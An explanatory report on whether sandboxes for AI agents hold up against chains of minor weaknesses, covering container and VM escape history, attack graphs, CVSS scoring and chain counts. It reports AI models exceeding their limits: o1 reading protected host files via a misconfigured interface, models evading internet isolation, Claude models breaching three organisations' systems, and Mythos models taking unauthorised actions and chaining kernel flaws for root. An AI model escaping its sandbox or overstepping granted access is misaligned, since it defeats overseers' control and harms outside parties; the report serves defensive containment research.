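# Whether sandboxes for AI agents survive chains of minor weaknesses

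## What is a sandbox for an AI agent, and what counts as an escape?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task in many steps, choosing each one based on the result of the last. A sandbox is an environment that lets a program run while limiting what it can reach. Developers who let an agent run code normally send its commands to a sandbox, so that any damage from a mistake or a hostile act falls on a disposable machine, often a simulated one. The model usually runs elsewhere, while its commands and the programs they start run inside the sandbox. An escape happens when those programs reach something outside the sandbox that its designers meant to keep off limits.

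Sandboxes for AI agents combine operating-system features, simulated hardware, network rules and outside servers. Any of these parts can have flaws, and many of the flaws look unimportant alone. A newer question than whether each part is secure is whether the whole sandbox can still contain a capable model that exploits several flaws in sequence.

### An attacker who starts inside

An agent that could only write text would give its user untested code. To repair a program, it has to read the project's files, run the program, install the packages (ready-made libraries of code) that the program needs, run the tests and try again. For this it needs a shell, a text interface for giving commands to the operating system. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes agents that read files, run shell commands and call outside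 tools, in many deployments with little or no human confirmation of each action. Because packages come from a server, a sandbox that allows the agent to install them cannot be completely sealed.

An intruder in an ordinary break-in puts much of their work into getting any code to run on the target, whereas an agent can run code from its first step. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) include this ability in their threat model (the statement of what an attacker can do and wants). They describe code execution as "granted by design rather than obtained through exploitation", which leaves the question of whether the agent can get out. In most of their tests, the agent also has administrator rights within its sandbox.

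The "attacker" in this model can be an agent with no malicious intent, such as one that pursues a harmless goal by forbidden means or follows instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page (prompt injection). Rashidi therefore separates the safety of the execution environment from the good behaviour of the model. A well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing limits its actions, and an environment that blocks an action regardless of intent also stops a hijacked model from taking it.

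### Confinement and containment

The problem of confining a program predates AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer who gives confidential data to a service program written by someone else can be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson listed several ways it could do so, such as writing to a file, encoding information in the bill, or varying the load on the computer so that another program could read a signal in the slowdown. The last is a covert channel, a path that was not intended for communication at all.

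Forbidding the confined program to call any other program (total isolation) would stop the leaks, but Lampson judged this quite impractical, since even innocuous requests to the supervisor (the operating system) can carry information. Lampson instead proposed a rule of transitivity, under which any untrusted program that a confined program calls must be confined too. The supervisor cannot be confined, so it must be trustworthy. Lampson argued that such a supervisor was possible, but hard to write because some of the leaks are so obscure. Lampson was concerned with leaked data, and an agent can do more than leak data, but its sandbox depends on trusted parts in the same way.

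Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, extended the problem to AI. They wanted barriers that would stop an unsafe system from falsifying its tests, tampering with its monitors or breaking into computers on the internet. They saw containment as a tool for testing and development, and explicitly not as a long-term solution to AI safety. They searched the public database of security flaws and found critical vulnerabilities, discovered within the previous two years, in every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at. They therefore proposed defence in depth, which combines systems that detect escape attempts with several dissimilar barriers, layered so that an attacker must break the inner ones before probing an outer one.

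Babcock and colleagues also graded containment by how much inconvenience researchers would accept. "Heavy" containment might restrict a system's output to a few yes-or-no answers. "Medium" containment adds modest costs, such as specialised hardware. "Light" containment covers virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. They thought light containment was unlikely to hold a superintelligent system, though useful against weaker ones. The usual sandboxes for agents in 2026 are light by this grading.

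### How four kinds of sandbox separate code from the host

The host is the machine that runs the sandbox. The kernel is the program at the core of the host's operating system, and it controls memory, files and devices. Other programs request access to these through system calls to the kernel. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles the system calls of the program inside.

In a container, the host's own kernel handles system calls. Linux features restrict which files, processes and networks the programs inside can see, and filters can block some system calls. But the same kernel runs everything else on the machine, so an attacker who compromises it controls the whole host. The developers of gVisor, an open-source alternative to ordinary containers, write that a program in a container is "only one system call away from host compromise". Filters reduce the attack surface, meaning all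 the code and services that a sandboxed program can interact with, but they work best when an administrator tailors them to one known program. A configuration loose enough for most programs leaves most of the kernel exposed. It is therefore hard to write a narrow filter for an agent that may install and run almost anything.

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control of only the simulated computer. A program called the hypervisor separates the VM from the host and handles transfers of control between them. The VM still shares the hypervisor, the code that imitates disks and network cards, and the physical processor. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but their *Security Model* adds that code imitating a device can be more complex than a simple system call, and that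 flaws in it are just as dangerous.

VMs also use extra memory and take time to start. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) write that the usual choice is between strong security with high overhead and weaker security with little overhead. They call this unacceptable for cloud providers that run many customers' code on the same hardware. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), they built a microVM, a virtual machine with few devices, which leaves less code to attack. According to AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology*, the program inside gets a network device, a storage device and a one-button keyboard, with no graphics and almost no support for legacy hardware.

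Removing devices from a VM does not protect against flaws in the processor. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023), in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, tested Firecracker against attacks that recover secrets from the traces a processor leaves when it does work early based on a guess. They found that the microVM itself offered little protection, and that some leaks persisted with the recommended countermeasures in place. AWS replied that additional measures protected its own services. It agreed that Firecracker depends on processor updates and on secure operating systems inside and outside the VM to protect against these attacks.

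gVisor takes a fourth route, a user-space kernel. It puts an ordinary program, the Sentry, in the place of the kernel and has it answer the sandboxed code's system calls. The developers rewrote the Linux interface from scratch in Go, a language that prevents a large class of memory errors, and no system call passes straight through to the host. The Sentry does make a limited set of calls of its own, so the host kernel remains reachable indirectly. To break out through the kernel, the developers say, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. The design thus already assumes an opponent who needs more than one flaw. It offers no general protection against processor leaks, and none against misuse of whatever files and network connections the operator has allowed.

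Not all agents run in the stronger sandboxes. Marchand and colleagues report that the largest providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, while much open-source agent software and many developers' own machines use standard Docker containers for speed and compatibility.

### Four boundaries that can fail

An agent can leave its sandbox through the host or over a network connection that someone opened on purpose. Four boundaries matter, and what it means for the sandbox to survive is different at each.

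| Boundary | What enforces it | The sandbox survives if |
|---|---|---|
| Container to host | The shared kernel and the container software | The agent cannot read or change anything on the host beyond the container's permitted view |
| Virtual machine to host | The hypervisor, the simulated devices and the processor | The agent, even with full control of the inner kernel, cannot run code on the host or read data belonging to the host or to another VM |
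| Sandbox to internet | Egress control: rules on which outside systems the sandbox may contact | The agent cannot communicate with an excluded system, either directly or through a relay |
| Sandbox to supporting services | The code and access checks of each outside system that the agent may use, such as a package server | The agent can use the service for its purpose, but cannot take control of it or reach the systems behind it |

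A sandbox can hold at one of these and fail at another. Marchand and colleagues placed their test containers inside virtual machines. A model that broke out of the container could read a file on the surrounding VM, which they counted as success, but the VM still confined it. An agent can also escape while the container and the hypervisor both work as intended, for example by taking over a package server that has internet access. gVisor's developers acknowledge that a sandbox "is not a substitute for a secure architecture". An attacker who can reach an exploitable service doesn't need to defeat the kernel.

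Lampson's transitivity rule applies most directly to supporting services. A package server, for example, is a program that the confined agent calls, so the server's operators must either confine it as strictly as the agent or have good reason to trust it. They can easily neglect to do either because the server seems like routine infrastructure.

### Flaws, primitives and chains

MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, defines a weakness in its *CWE Glossary* as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is the resulting flaw, which an attacker can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The *misconfiguration* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term as an incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities. NIST generally also counts configuration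 errors as vulnerabilities, though one of its validation programmes reserves the word for flaws in software. The narrower usage is more convenient for sandboxes because the remedies differ. A software maker can repair a vulnerability for all its users with one update, but a misconfiguration stays until the people who run that machine notice it.

A recognised software flaw receives a public identifier, called a CVE, and remains usable on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about when someone finds or uses it. NIST's *zero day attack* entry also covers attacks on previously unknown vulnerabilities in hardware and firmware. An operator can check a sandbox for known flaws, but can only guard against zero-days by setting up the sandbox so that a single one is not enough for an escape.

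A single flaw often gives an attacker only a limited ability, called a primitive, such as reading a piece of memory. *PrimSynth* (2026), which describes a system that searches for primitives in the Linux kernel, traces the formal definition to work by Branco and colleagues in 2018. They described primitives by how much freedom the attacker has over the address, content, operation, number of repetitions and timing. A primitive with fewer restrictions is stronger. Attackers also have reusable techniques for turning one primitive into another, usually a more useful one.

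A chain is a sequence of weaknesses in which each makes the next one usable. *Hybrid Privilege Escalation and Remote Code Execution Exploit Chains* (2025) defines it in essentially the same way, as two or more interdependent exploits in which the result of each enables the next. MITRE calls the later weaknesses "resultant", meaning that attackers can exploit them only after exploiting another weakness. An inspector who examines a resultant weakness in isolation may therefore correctly conclude that nobody can exploit it.

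The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual measure of severity, scores each flaw separately from 0 to 10. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* lists the bands in the current versions as Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0). NIST states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Its national database scores only the innate characteristics of each flaw and leaves organisations to work out what the flaw would mean in their own systems.

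In a chain, a weakness counts as minor if it is scored Low or Medium, or has no score, and does not by itself carry the agent across any of the four boundaries. The second condition is needed because unscored weaknesses can be serious. Misconfigurations on a private machine have no CVE, for example, but Marchand and colleagues list containers with excessive privileges among the most direct ways to escape. A chain that includes a High or Critical weakness is weaker evidence about minor ones, because an operator who patches by score should have dealt with that weakness early.

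### Three cases that look alike from outside

Reports of AI systems "escaping" cover different events. In the first kind, testers tell a model to escape. In SandboxEscapeBench, a test set that Marchand and colleagues built, the model is told that it is in a container and that its goal is to get out. Such a test measures a model's ability to escape, but not how often it would try unprompted.

In the second kind, the model leaves the sandbox in the course of completing another task. Marchand and colleagues describe an early example from 2024, in which OpenAI's o1 model, while attempting a hacking exercise, found a misconfigured management interface on the host and used it to read protected files. A far more serious case followed in July 2026, when, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, models under evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet.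 Such events are evidence of both what models can do and how they behave when nobody has set up an escape test.

In the third kind, the sandbox was never complete. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from a third-party test environment, or while interacting with it, and had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic later explained that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The incidents count as escapes because the models reached what the designers meant to keep out of reach. They show how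 people set up sandboxes and how models behave in them, but they provide almost no evidence about how strong a correctly built sandbox is, because the models had no barrier to the internet to defeat.

Another incident does not meet the definition of an escape. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so it broke the rules of the test without crossing the boundary between the sandbox and the internet.

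## How were containers and virtual machines escaped before capable AI models?

Security researchers, and sometimes criminals, were breaking out of virtual machines and containers long before AI agents could. The best-known cases date from 2008 to late 2025. Most of these escapes needed only one flaw, and specialists built the ones that chained several together.

### Virtual machines

By the mid-2000s, companies used virtual machines (VMs) partly for safety, assuming that programs inside a VM could not affect anything outside it. Core Security's *Path Traversal Vulnerability in VMware's Shared Folders Implementation* (2008) showed that in VMware's desktop products, a program in a VM could read and write any file on the host if the user had shared even one folder. The flaw was in the shared folders feature, which passed files between the VM and the host and was on by default.

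VMware had already tried to fix this flaw in 2007. The software checked each file path before converting it to another text encoding, so a path could pass the check and become dangerous once converted. The 2007 fix made the conversion stricter but still ran it after the check. Gerardo Richarte of Core Security found the remaining flaw while writing an exploit for the older one. Core reported it in October 2007, and VMware published its advisory and fixes in March 2008, after several postponements.

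In a statement carried by Route Fifty's *VMware vulnerability allows users to escape virtual environment* (2008), Core's technology chief concluded that "virtualization is not immune to security flaws". INCIBE's *CVE-2008-0923* (2008), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives the VMware flaw a severity score of 6.9, or Medium, although it was enough by itself for a complete escape.

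Such escapes still seemed so exotic a year later that Pwnie Awards' *The 2009 Pwnie Nominee For Best Privilege Escalation Bug* (2009) compared them to unicorns, which people had read about but never seen. The nominee, Cloudburst, was an exploit by Kostya Kortchinsky of the security firm Immunity. It used a flaw in VMware's simulated graphics card. The host has to interpret drawing commands that the VM writes, and as Kortchinsky's *Cloudburst* (2009) puts it, "Parsing means potential bugs." Some of the commands seemed to date from the earliest VMware products. One of them didn't check its boundaries properly, so an attacker could read almost any memory belonging to the host program that ran the VM, but could write to only a few kilobytes of it. Kortchinsky thought this limited ability to write was probably useless in practice.

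Kortchinsky's finished exploit ran code reliably on Linux and Windows hosts, and on VMware's server product. The paper leaves out other flaws that Kortchinsky had found. According to its abstract, Kortchinsky's talk would explain how to combine the primitives to defeat two standard protections: placing code at random addresses and refusing to execute data. Random addresses are a major reason VM escapes so often take more than one step, because an attacker who can write to memory usually also needs a way to read it to find out where to write.

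VMware released a patch in April 2009. Immunity then added the Cloudburst exploit to Canvas, its commercial testing tool, so customers could use the exploit even if they could not have written it themselves, according to Dark Reading's *'Cloudburst' memory-corruption exploit released with Immunity's new version of Canvas*.

VENOM, which Jason Geffner of the security firm CrowdStrike disclosed in May 2015, was a flaw in a simulated floppy disk controller, a device few people still used. CrowdStrike's *VENOM Vulnerability Details* (2015) explains that malicious code in a VM could exploit it to run code on the host. The controller was part of QEMU, an open-source program that imitates hardware, and the Xen and KVM hypervisors used it too. Help Net Security's *11-year-old VM escape bug opens host machines to compromise* reported that the flaw had existed since 2004 and that nobody had yet seen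 attackers use it.

In eWEEK's *VENOM Driver Flaw Puts Cloud Services, Virtualized Servers at Risk*, Geffner said the flaw was unusual because it worked in the default configuration. Even administrators who had disabled the floppy drive were often exposed, because an unrelated bug kept the controller running. For eleven years, attackers could have escaped from many cloud machines through a device that almost none of those machines needed and that a microVM would leave out.

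In March 2017, a team from the Chinese company Qihoo 360 publicly demonstrated a multi-flaw escape at Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for working attacks on current software. The team started from a web page opened inside a VM and gained control of the host by using flaws in Microsoft's Edge browser, the Windows kernel and VMware Workstation. It won $105,000. Only the VMware flaw crossed the boundary between the VM and the host. The other two gave the team control of the VM, so an agent that already had administrator rights there would have needed only the VMware flaw. A rival team from Tencent used a Windows kernel flaw and then two flaws in Workstation, one that leaked memory and one that corrupted it.

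Attackers were using a chain of this sort outside contests by March 2025, when Broadcom, VMware's owner, disclosed three flaws that Microsoft had reported. The first, with a CVSS score of 9.3, let a VM's administrator run code in the host process that serves that VM. The second, at 8.2, let code in that process write to the hypervisor's kernel and escape a second sandbox around the process. The third, at 7.1, leaked the process's memory and was in the code for shared folders, the same feature that had failed in 2008. The case is good evidence that real attackers chain flaws across layers, but all three flaws scored High or Critical, so it isn't evidence that attackers can do this with minor ones.

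### Containers

In June 2014, when Docker was little more than a year old, the researcher Sebastian Krahmer published a program that exploited Docker's default settings to read the host's files from inside a container. Linux divides an administrator's powers into units called capabilities, and early versions of Docker removed only those on a list of dangerous ones. One capability missing from that list was enough to reach the host's files. Docker 1.0, released the same month, instead removed every capability that was not on a short list of permitted ones, so a dangerous capability would be removed even if Docker's developers had overlooked it.

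Dirty COW, disclosed in 2016 after about nine years in the Linux kernel, was a flaw in how the kernel handled memory that programs share until one of them changes it. *Comparing Security and Efficiency of WebAssembly and Linux Containers* (2024) reports several working escapes that used it, including one that gained administrator control of the host from a container with no special privileges. The escapes needed no flaw in the container software, because container security "is predicated on kernel integrity" (Edwards and Freeman, *A Compendium of Container Escapes*, 2019).

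The flaw that most damaged confidence in containers became public in February 2019. Dragon Sector (2019), a Polish hacking team, had set out to take over the host from a Docker container with default or hardened settings, and gained full administrator rights. The flaw was in runc, the program that sets up and starts containers for Docker and much other container software, and it affected every release to that date, a span of more than three years. It exposed the host's copy of runc to the container, so malicious code inside could overwrite it. The attack required someone outside to start a malicious container image or run a command in a container that the attacker already controlled. That requirement would hardly have been an obstacle in an agent's sandbox, where outside software constantly runs commands in the container.

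Dirty Pipe, another kernel flaw, was disclosed in 2022 after about a year and a half in the kernel. It let a program overwrite files it should only have been able to read. The public list *container breakout vulnerabilities* records a full breakout that used it. The list calls it tricky to decide which Linux flaws count as container escapes, and generally includes those with a demonstrated escape. Another kernel flaw on the list, also from 2022, allows an escape only if certain isolation layers are absent, so a container's exposure depended on its configuration as well as on kernel patches.

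Three more flaws in runc became public in November 2025. *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025), from CNCF, the foundation that oversees much of the open-source container software, describes how they let an attacker misdirect runc to the wrong file while it prepared a container. Two affected every known release. One of the three, with a CVSS score of 7.3, also bypassed Linux's security modules, which enforce additional access rules, and could crash the host or lead to a full breakout.

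Such mistakes recur. *Bulkhead* (2026) lists path-handling flaws from 2017 to 2026 in Docker, runc, Podman and Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of containers. In some cases the software checked a path that then changed before use, and in others it resolved the path to the wrong location. The 2008 VMware flaw came from a similar gap between checking a path and using it. The list's later entries include Auto-GPT and OpenClaw, two programs for running AI agents.

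### Single flaws, chains and misconfigurations

Six of these ten cases relied on a single flaw: the VMware shared folders, VENOM, Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe and both runc episodes. The three runc flaws of 2025 could each lead to a breakout on its own. The Pwn2Own escape and the 2025 attacks on VMware were chains, and Cloudburst was close to one because Kortchinsky combined several primitives. Docker's 2014 problem was a misconfiguration in its default settings.

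Famous cases may not be typical, but most of the escape exploits in a more systematic count also used a single flaw. Reeves, Tian and colleagues, in *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes*, collected 59 CVEs from 2016 to March 2021 in 11 container runtimes, which are programs such as runc that start and run containers. Forty of the 59 were rated High or Critical. They found public exploits for 28 of the CVEs, and 13 of those 28 led to an escape. Nine exploits covered these 13 CVEs. Seven of the exploits used one CVE each, and the other two used three each.

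Those two exceptions were rkt, a since-abandoned rival to Docker, and Kata Containers, which wraps containers in small virtual machines. All three rkt CVEs concerned one command that ran inside the container without the usual restrictions, so the "chain" was nearly a single mistake. The Kata exploit was longer, as one would expect, because the attacker had more than one boundary to cross.

Reeves and colleagues point out that attackers may keep exploits private for use as zero-days. Long chains take a lot of work to build and lose their value once someone patches a link, so attackers are probably most likely to keep these exploits private. The public record may therefore undercount them.

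It certainly undercounts misconfigurations, which often have no CVE. Edwards and Freeman sorted escapes into flaws in the container software, insecure deployment and kernel exploitation, and concluded that flaws in the container software were "awesome, but probably not how you'll get popped". Their examples of insecure deployment included giving a container access to Docker's own controls, running it in a "privileged" mode that removes most of the isolation, and sharing sensitive host directories with it. Another conference talk, listed in InfoconDB's *Outside the Box*, also complained that people assumed an escape needed a kernel flaw or an elaborate custom exploit, while the speakers kept finding real systems with exposed controls and weak settings.

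Misconfiguration was probably the most common way to escape in practice, but this is based on the experience of professional testers, since nobody seems to have counted. Among published software flaws, single flaws that allowed an escape on their own were the most common, and chains were the rarest of the three routes.

The categories also overlap more than this sorting suggests. *A compendium of container escapes* (Edwards, Help Net Security, 2019) describes a kernel exploit that failed against a container started by hand in Docker but worked under Kubernetes, which at that time disabled the system call filter by default. The attacker needed both the kernel flaw and the missing filter, but an incident report would probably have listed only the kernel flaw. Other escapes recorded as single flaws may also have depended on a second weakness.

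Containers had many weaknesses that attackers could try to combine. Jarkas, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *A Container Security Survey*, catalogued over 200 across the software and hardware on which containers depend, and grouped them into five layers: hardware, kernel, container runtime, orchestration (the software that manages many containers) and the applications inside. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (2025) found a similar spread, with seven risks in the container runtime, nine in the host and fifteen in networks and orchestration. The number of attacks or workable combinations can't be inferred from these catalogues, and most pairs of weaknesses on a list of 200 would be of no use to an attacker.

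### Why chains were rare

An attacker who finds an exposed control interface has no reason to chain weaknesses together. Marchand and colleagues had security experts estimate how long each of 18 known escapes would take a professional experienced in container escapes. The experts estimated under half an hour for the simplest misconfigurations, and longer for escapes that required a multi-stage exploit or knowledge of a specific flaw.

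Where the easy routes were closed, escapes were limited mainly by human effort, because few people could do the work and they took a long time to become good at it. In *Bugs Of Yore*, a talk on escaping from VMware, Sialveras (2024) said that a complex target "can be frustrating in the beginning" and that researchers find bugs more efficiently the longer they spend on it. Pwn2Own prizes of about $100,000 for one working chain give a rough idea of what this labour cost. At that price, an attacker would choose a valuable target and would be unlikely to try hundreds of weak combinations in case one worked.

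Some of this effort carried over from one exploit to the next. *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security*, published in 2018, examined 11 exploits that still broke out of containers and gained higher privileges, and all of them followed the same four-step pattern. Sialveras recommended looking for primitives that are robust and reusable. Skilled attackers could therefore work faster over time, but they still had to adapt to each new target by hand.

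Exploits were also unreliable. Cloudburst's write primitive depended on what happened to lie next to the screen's memory, and making the whole exploit work across several operating systems took enough effort that Kortchinsky featured it in the talk. Kernel exploits often need adjusting to the exact version of the kernel. One technique that Edwards and Freeman presented could freeze the host. Flaws that depend on timing may need many attempts. In a chain, a failure at any step can end the attack or crash the machine, which may alert its owner. The attacker then has to find out which step failed and why, often without being able to see the host. Edwards nevertheless said, "We know that everything can be hacked. It's a matter of resources and time."

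## How do minor weaknesses add up to an escape?

An attacker can exploit a weakness only under certain conditions, such as having an account on the machine or being able to contact a particular program. In a chain, exploiting one weakness gives the attacker an ability that meets a condition for exploiting the next. The chain becomes an escape when its last step crosses one of the sandbox's boundaries.

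A made-up sandbox with five weaknesses, A to E, shows how this works. At first, the agent can only run code inside the sandbox. Abilities 1, 2 and 3 are intermediate steps that are useless by themselves.

| Weakness | What the agent needs | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| A | Running code in the sandbox | Ability 1 |
| B | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
| C | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
| D | Ability 2 | Escape |
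| E | Ability 3 | Escape |

The agent can escape by using A, B and D in that order, or A, C and D. If the operator fixes B, the agent can use C instead, but fixing either A or D blocks both routes. E leads straight out of the sandbox, but the agent can't use it because it requires ability 3, which nothing here provides. If a software update later introduced a weakness that provided ability 3, E would become dangerous even though E itself hadn't changed.

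An inspector who checked the five weaknesses one at a time would find that the agent can exploit only A at the start, and that doing so gives it nothing of value. The inspector could reasonably dismiss all five.

### Two harmless flaws in OpenBSD

Anthropic published a real case of this kind in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a new model in a container with no internet access, giving it the source code of various programs and asking it to find vulnerabilities. One target was OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

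The model found two flaws in the code that handles network connections. One was a missing check on incoming data, which Carlini and colleagues call "typically harmless". The other was a memory error in code that was "normally unreachable". Because the check was missing, some incoming data could reach the memory error and crash the machine. Human reviewers had missed the vulnerability for 27 years.

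This bug would have let an attacker repeatedly crash machines over the network, but not control them or read anything on them, so it was not an escape. It still required two flaws that an inspector could correctly have dismissed one by one. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

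### Attack graphs

Researchers were mapping combinations of weaknesses long before AI models could find them. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) defines an attack graph as a compact representation of all the paths through a system that end with the intruder's success. Red teams, which test a system by attacking it with its owner's permission, used to draw these graphs by hand. *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004), a collection of papers on attack graphs, calls drawing them by hand impractical beyond a hundred nodes.

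Their software drew the graphs automatically. An analyst describes the network, the intruder's starting position, an outcome that must never happen, and each available attack with its conditions and effects. A model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach, then finds every sequence of attacks that leads to the forbidden outcome. The search covers only what the analyst described, so if the analyst leaves out a weakness, the graph will also lack every chain that depends on it.

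The graph can also show what to fix. In a small example with two target machines and four attacks, the intruder needed three of the attacks, so preventing any one of those three was enough to stop the intruder. Longstaff and Wing proved that finding the smallest sufficient set of fixes is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every large case. They offer a fast method for finding a sufficient set, though it may be larger than necessary. They also calculated that the intruder had a 20% chance of succeeding undetected in one version of the example, but they based this on detection rates they had chosen arbitrarily.

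The analysis took about five seconds on the small example, but two hours after Longstaff and Wing added two machines, four attacks, several vulnerabilities and a more flexible firewall. Most of the two hours was spent on an inefficient step in building the graph, not on the model checking.

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) handles much larger networks by using general rules of the form "if these facts hold, the attacker gains this ability". It assumes that gaining one ability never makes the attacker lose another, so the program doesn't have to track the order of the steps. It adds abilities to a list until no rule yields a new one. The program analysed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in about 16 seconds.

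Ou and colleagues also tried the program on part of a real network with 700 users. The workstations had four known vulnerabilities, and the program found that one of them let an outsider reach users' files. The administrators fixed that one. They could leave the other three, all in the kernel, because an attacker needed an account to exploit them and only trusted people had accounts. That was sensible at the time, since fixing the kernel meant restarting machines that people were using. But an AI agent that runs code on such a machine is in effect an untrusted local user, so the same three flaws would be a serious risk.

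MulVAL can also test what would happen if someone discovered a new flaw. On a simulated network with 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of program, this took 12 seconds for one hypothetical flaw and 273 seconds for two, because the software had to try every pair of programs. Twenty programs make 190 pairs but 4,845 sets of four, so the test slows down quickly as the number of hypothetical flaws rises.

A more serious limitation for sandboxes is that MulVAL, which covered 84% of the vulnerabilities in its Linux test set, left out those that only leak or alter data. Ou and colleagues thought that attackers mostly combined flaws that gave them higher privileges. But an attacker often needs a leak to get past randomized memory addresses, so MulVAL left out many of the flaws most likely to serve as minor links in a chain. Its main assumption also suits networks better than kernels, where a failed step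 can crash the machine and make the attacker lose everything gained so far. Neither program can find a new way to combine two primitives, because a person has to write the rule.

### Scoring flaws one at a time

Most organisations rank flaws by CVSS score rather than drawing attack graphs, and the scores leave out the connections between flaws. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by FIRST, the non-profit that maintains the system, tells analysts to count only the damage they are confident an attacker can do. Without such a rule, analysts could justify a top score for almost anything. Suppose a flaw reveals the administrator's password to anyone on the network. The analyst should count the loss of the secret but not a takeover of the machine, because the attacker may have nowhere to type the password in. But another weakness might give the attacker a place to log in.

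FIRST gives advice on scoring chains, though it notes that chaining is "not a formal metric". It says the analyst should list the flaws in the chain with their separate scores, and may then work out a combined score using the easiest attack conditions and the worst impact found among them. In FIRST's example, one flaw lets a stranger on the internet run code but do little damage, and another does severe damage but requires an account on the machine. Together, they let a stranger do severe damage. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), for the previous version of CVSS, gives the same advice.

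The method works in that example because one of the flaws was already severe. If every flaw in a chain has a low impact, the chain's calculated impact is also low. The formula therefore fails when the damage comes from combining flaws, such as two primitives that are each nearly useless without the other.

Fixed thresholds make this worse. Under the payment card industry's rules, as FIRST describes them, merchants had to show that none of their systems had a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more, so a system with thirty flaws scoring 3.9 each would have passed.

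### Counting possible chains

The number of possible chains grows much faster than the number of weaknesses. The five weaknesses in the made-up sandbox can form 205 ordered sequences of one to four weaknesses, only two of which end in an escape. The table extends the count to larger imaginary sandboxes and assumes that one sequence in 10,000 works.

| Weaknesses | One link | Two links | Three links | Four links | Total | Expected to work |
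|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 720 | 5,040 | 5,860 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 380 | 6,840 | 116,280 | 123,520 | 12 |

If a chain consists of up to four different weaknesses in a set order, doubling the number of weaknesses from ten to twenty multiplies the possible chains by about 21. An operator who removes just one of the twenty cuts the number of possible chains by about a fifth, to 99,199.

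However, the rate of one in 10,000 is invented, and the expected number of working chains is proportional to it. At one in a million, twenty weaknesses would give an average of 0.12 working chains instead of twelve. The calculation also assumes that long sequences are as likely to work as short ones. Because 94% of the sequences have four links, nearly all of the twelve expected chains are long ones.

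In practice, each weakness in a chain has to make the next one exploitable. Suppose each of the twenty weaknesses has a 1% chance of leading to any other given weakness. Each then leads to only 0.19 others on average, and long chains are much rarer than short ones. If the chance is 10%, each leads to 1.9 others on average, and long chains outnumber short ones. The chance that one weakness leads to another therefore matters at least as much as the number of weaknesses.

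Some sandboxes can have no way out even when the average is twelve working chains. Chains share links, as both routes in the made-up sandbox share A and D, so one sandbox might have dozens of working chains and another none because a single necessary ability is missing. The count also leaves out whether an attacker can find a chain, whether it works reliably, whether anyone notices, and whether the layers it crosses tend to fail together.

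Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel that allowed improper writes to memory, many of which an attacker could trigger over the network. Even after several thousand scans, the model could not exploit any of them because of the kernel's layered protections. But when it started with an ordinary user's account, it gained full control of the machine in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or sometimes four flaws. An agent in a container also starts on the machine, although the container's settings may block some of the flaws that an ordinary user could reach.

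### Fixes without a security label

An operator can break a chain by installing the fix for any link that the attacker can't replace. This is harder when nobody has labelled it a security fix. Developers repair thousands of ordinary bugs, and some turn out to be exploitable. If an operator or a Linux distributor takes only changes marked as security fixes, an unmarked one may not reach users until the next general upgrade. Meanwhile, attackers can find the bug by studying the public patch, which Carlini and colleagues call "a roadmap to the bug".

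A flaw can be more serious than its label suggests. In 2024, an automated testing tool found a bug in the Linux kernel and classified it as an improper read of memory, because the read happened first. The same bug also let an attacker change memory, which is much more useful for an attack. Developers fixed the bug, and Mythos Preview later built a working exploit for it that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The exploit needed a permission that most hardened machines don't grant.

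In a wider test, Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 memory flaws in the kernel from 2024 and 2025. It picked out 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to use these to gain full control succeeded, combining them with other flaws where necessary. All 100 flaws were already public, so they threatened only machines that hadn't been updated.

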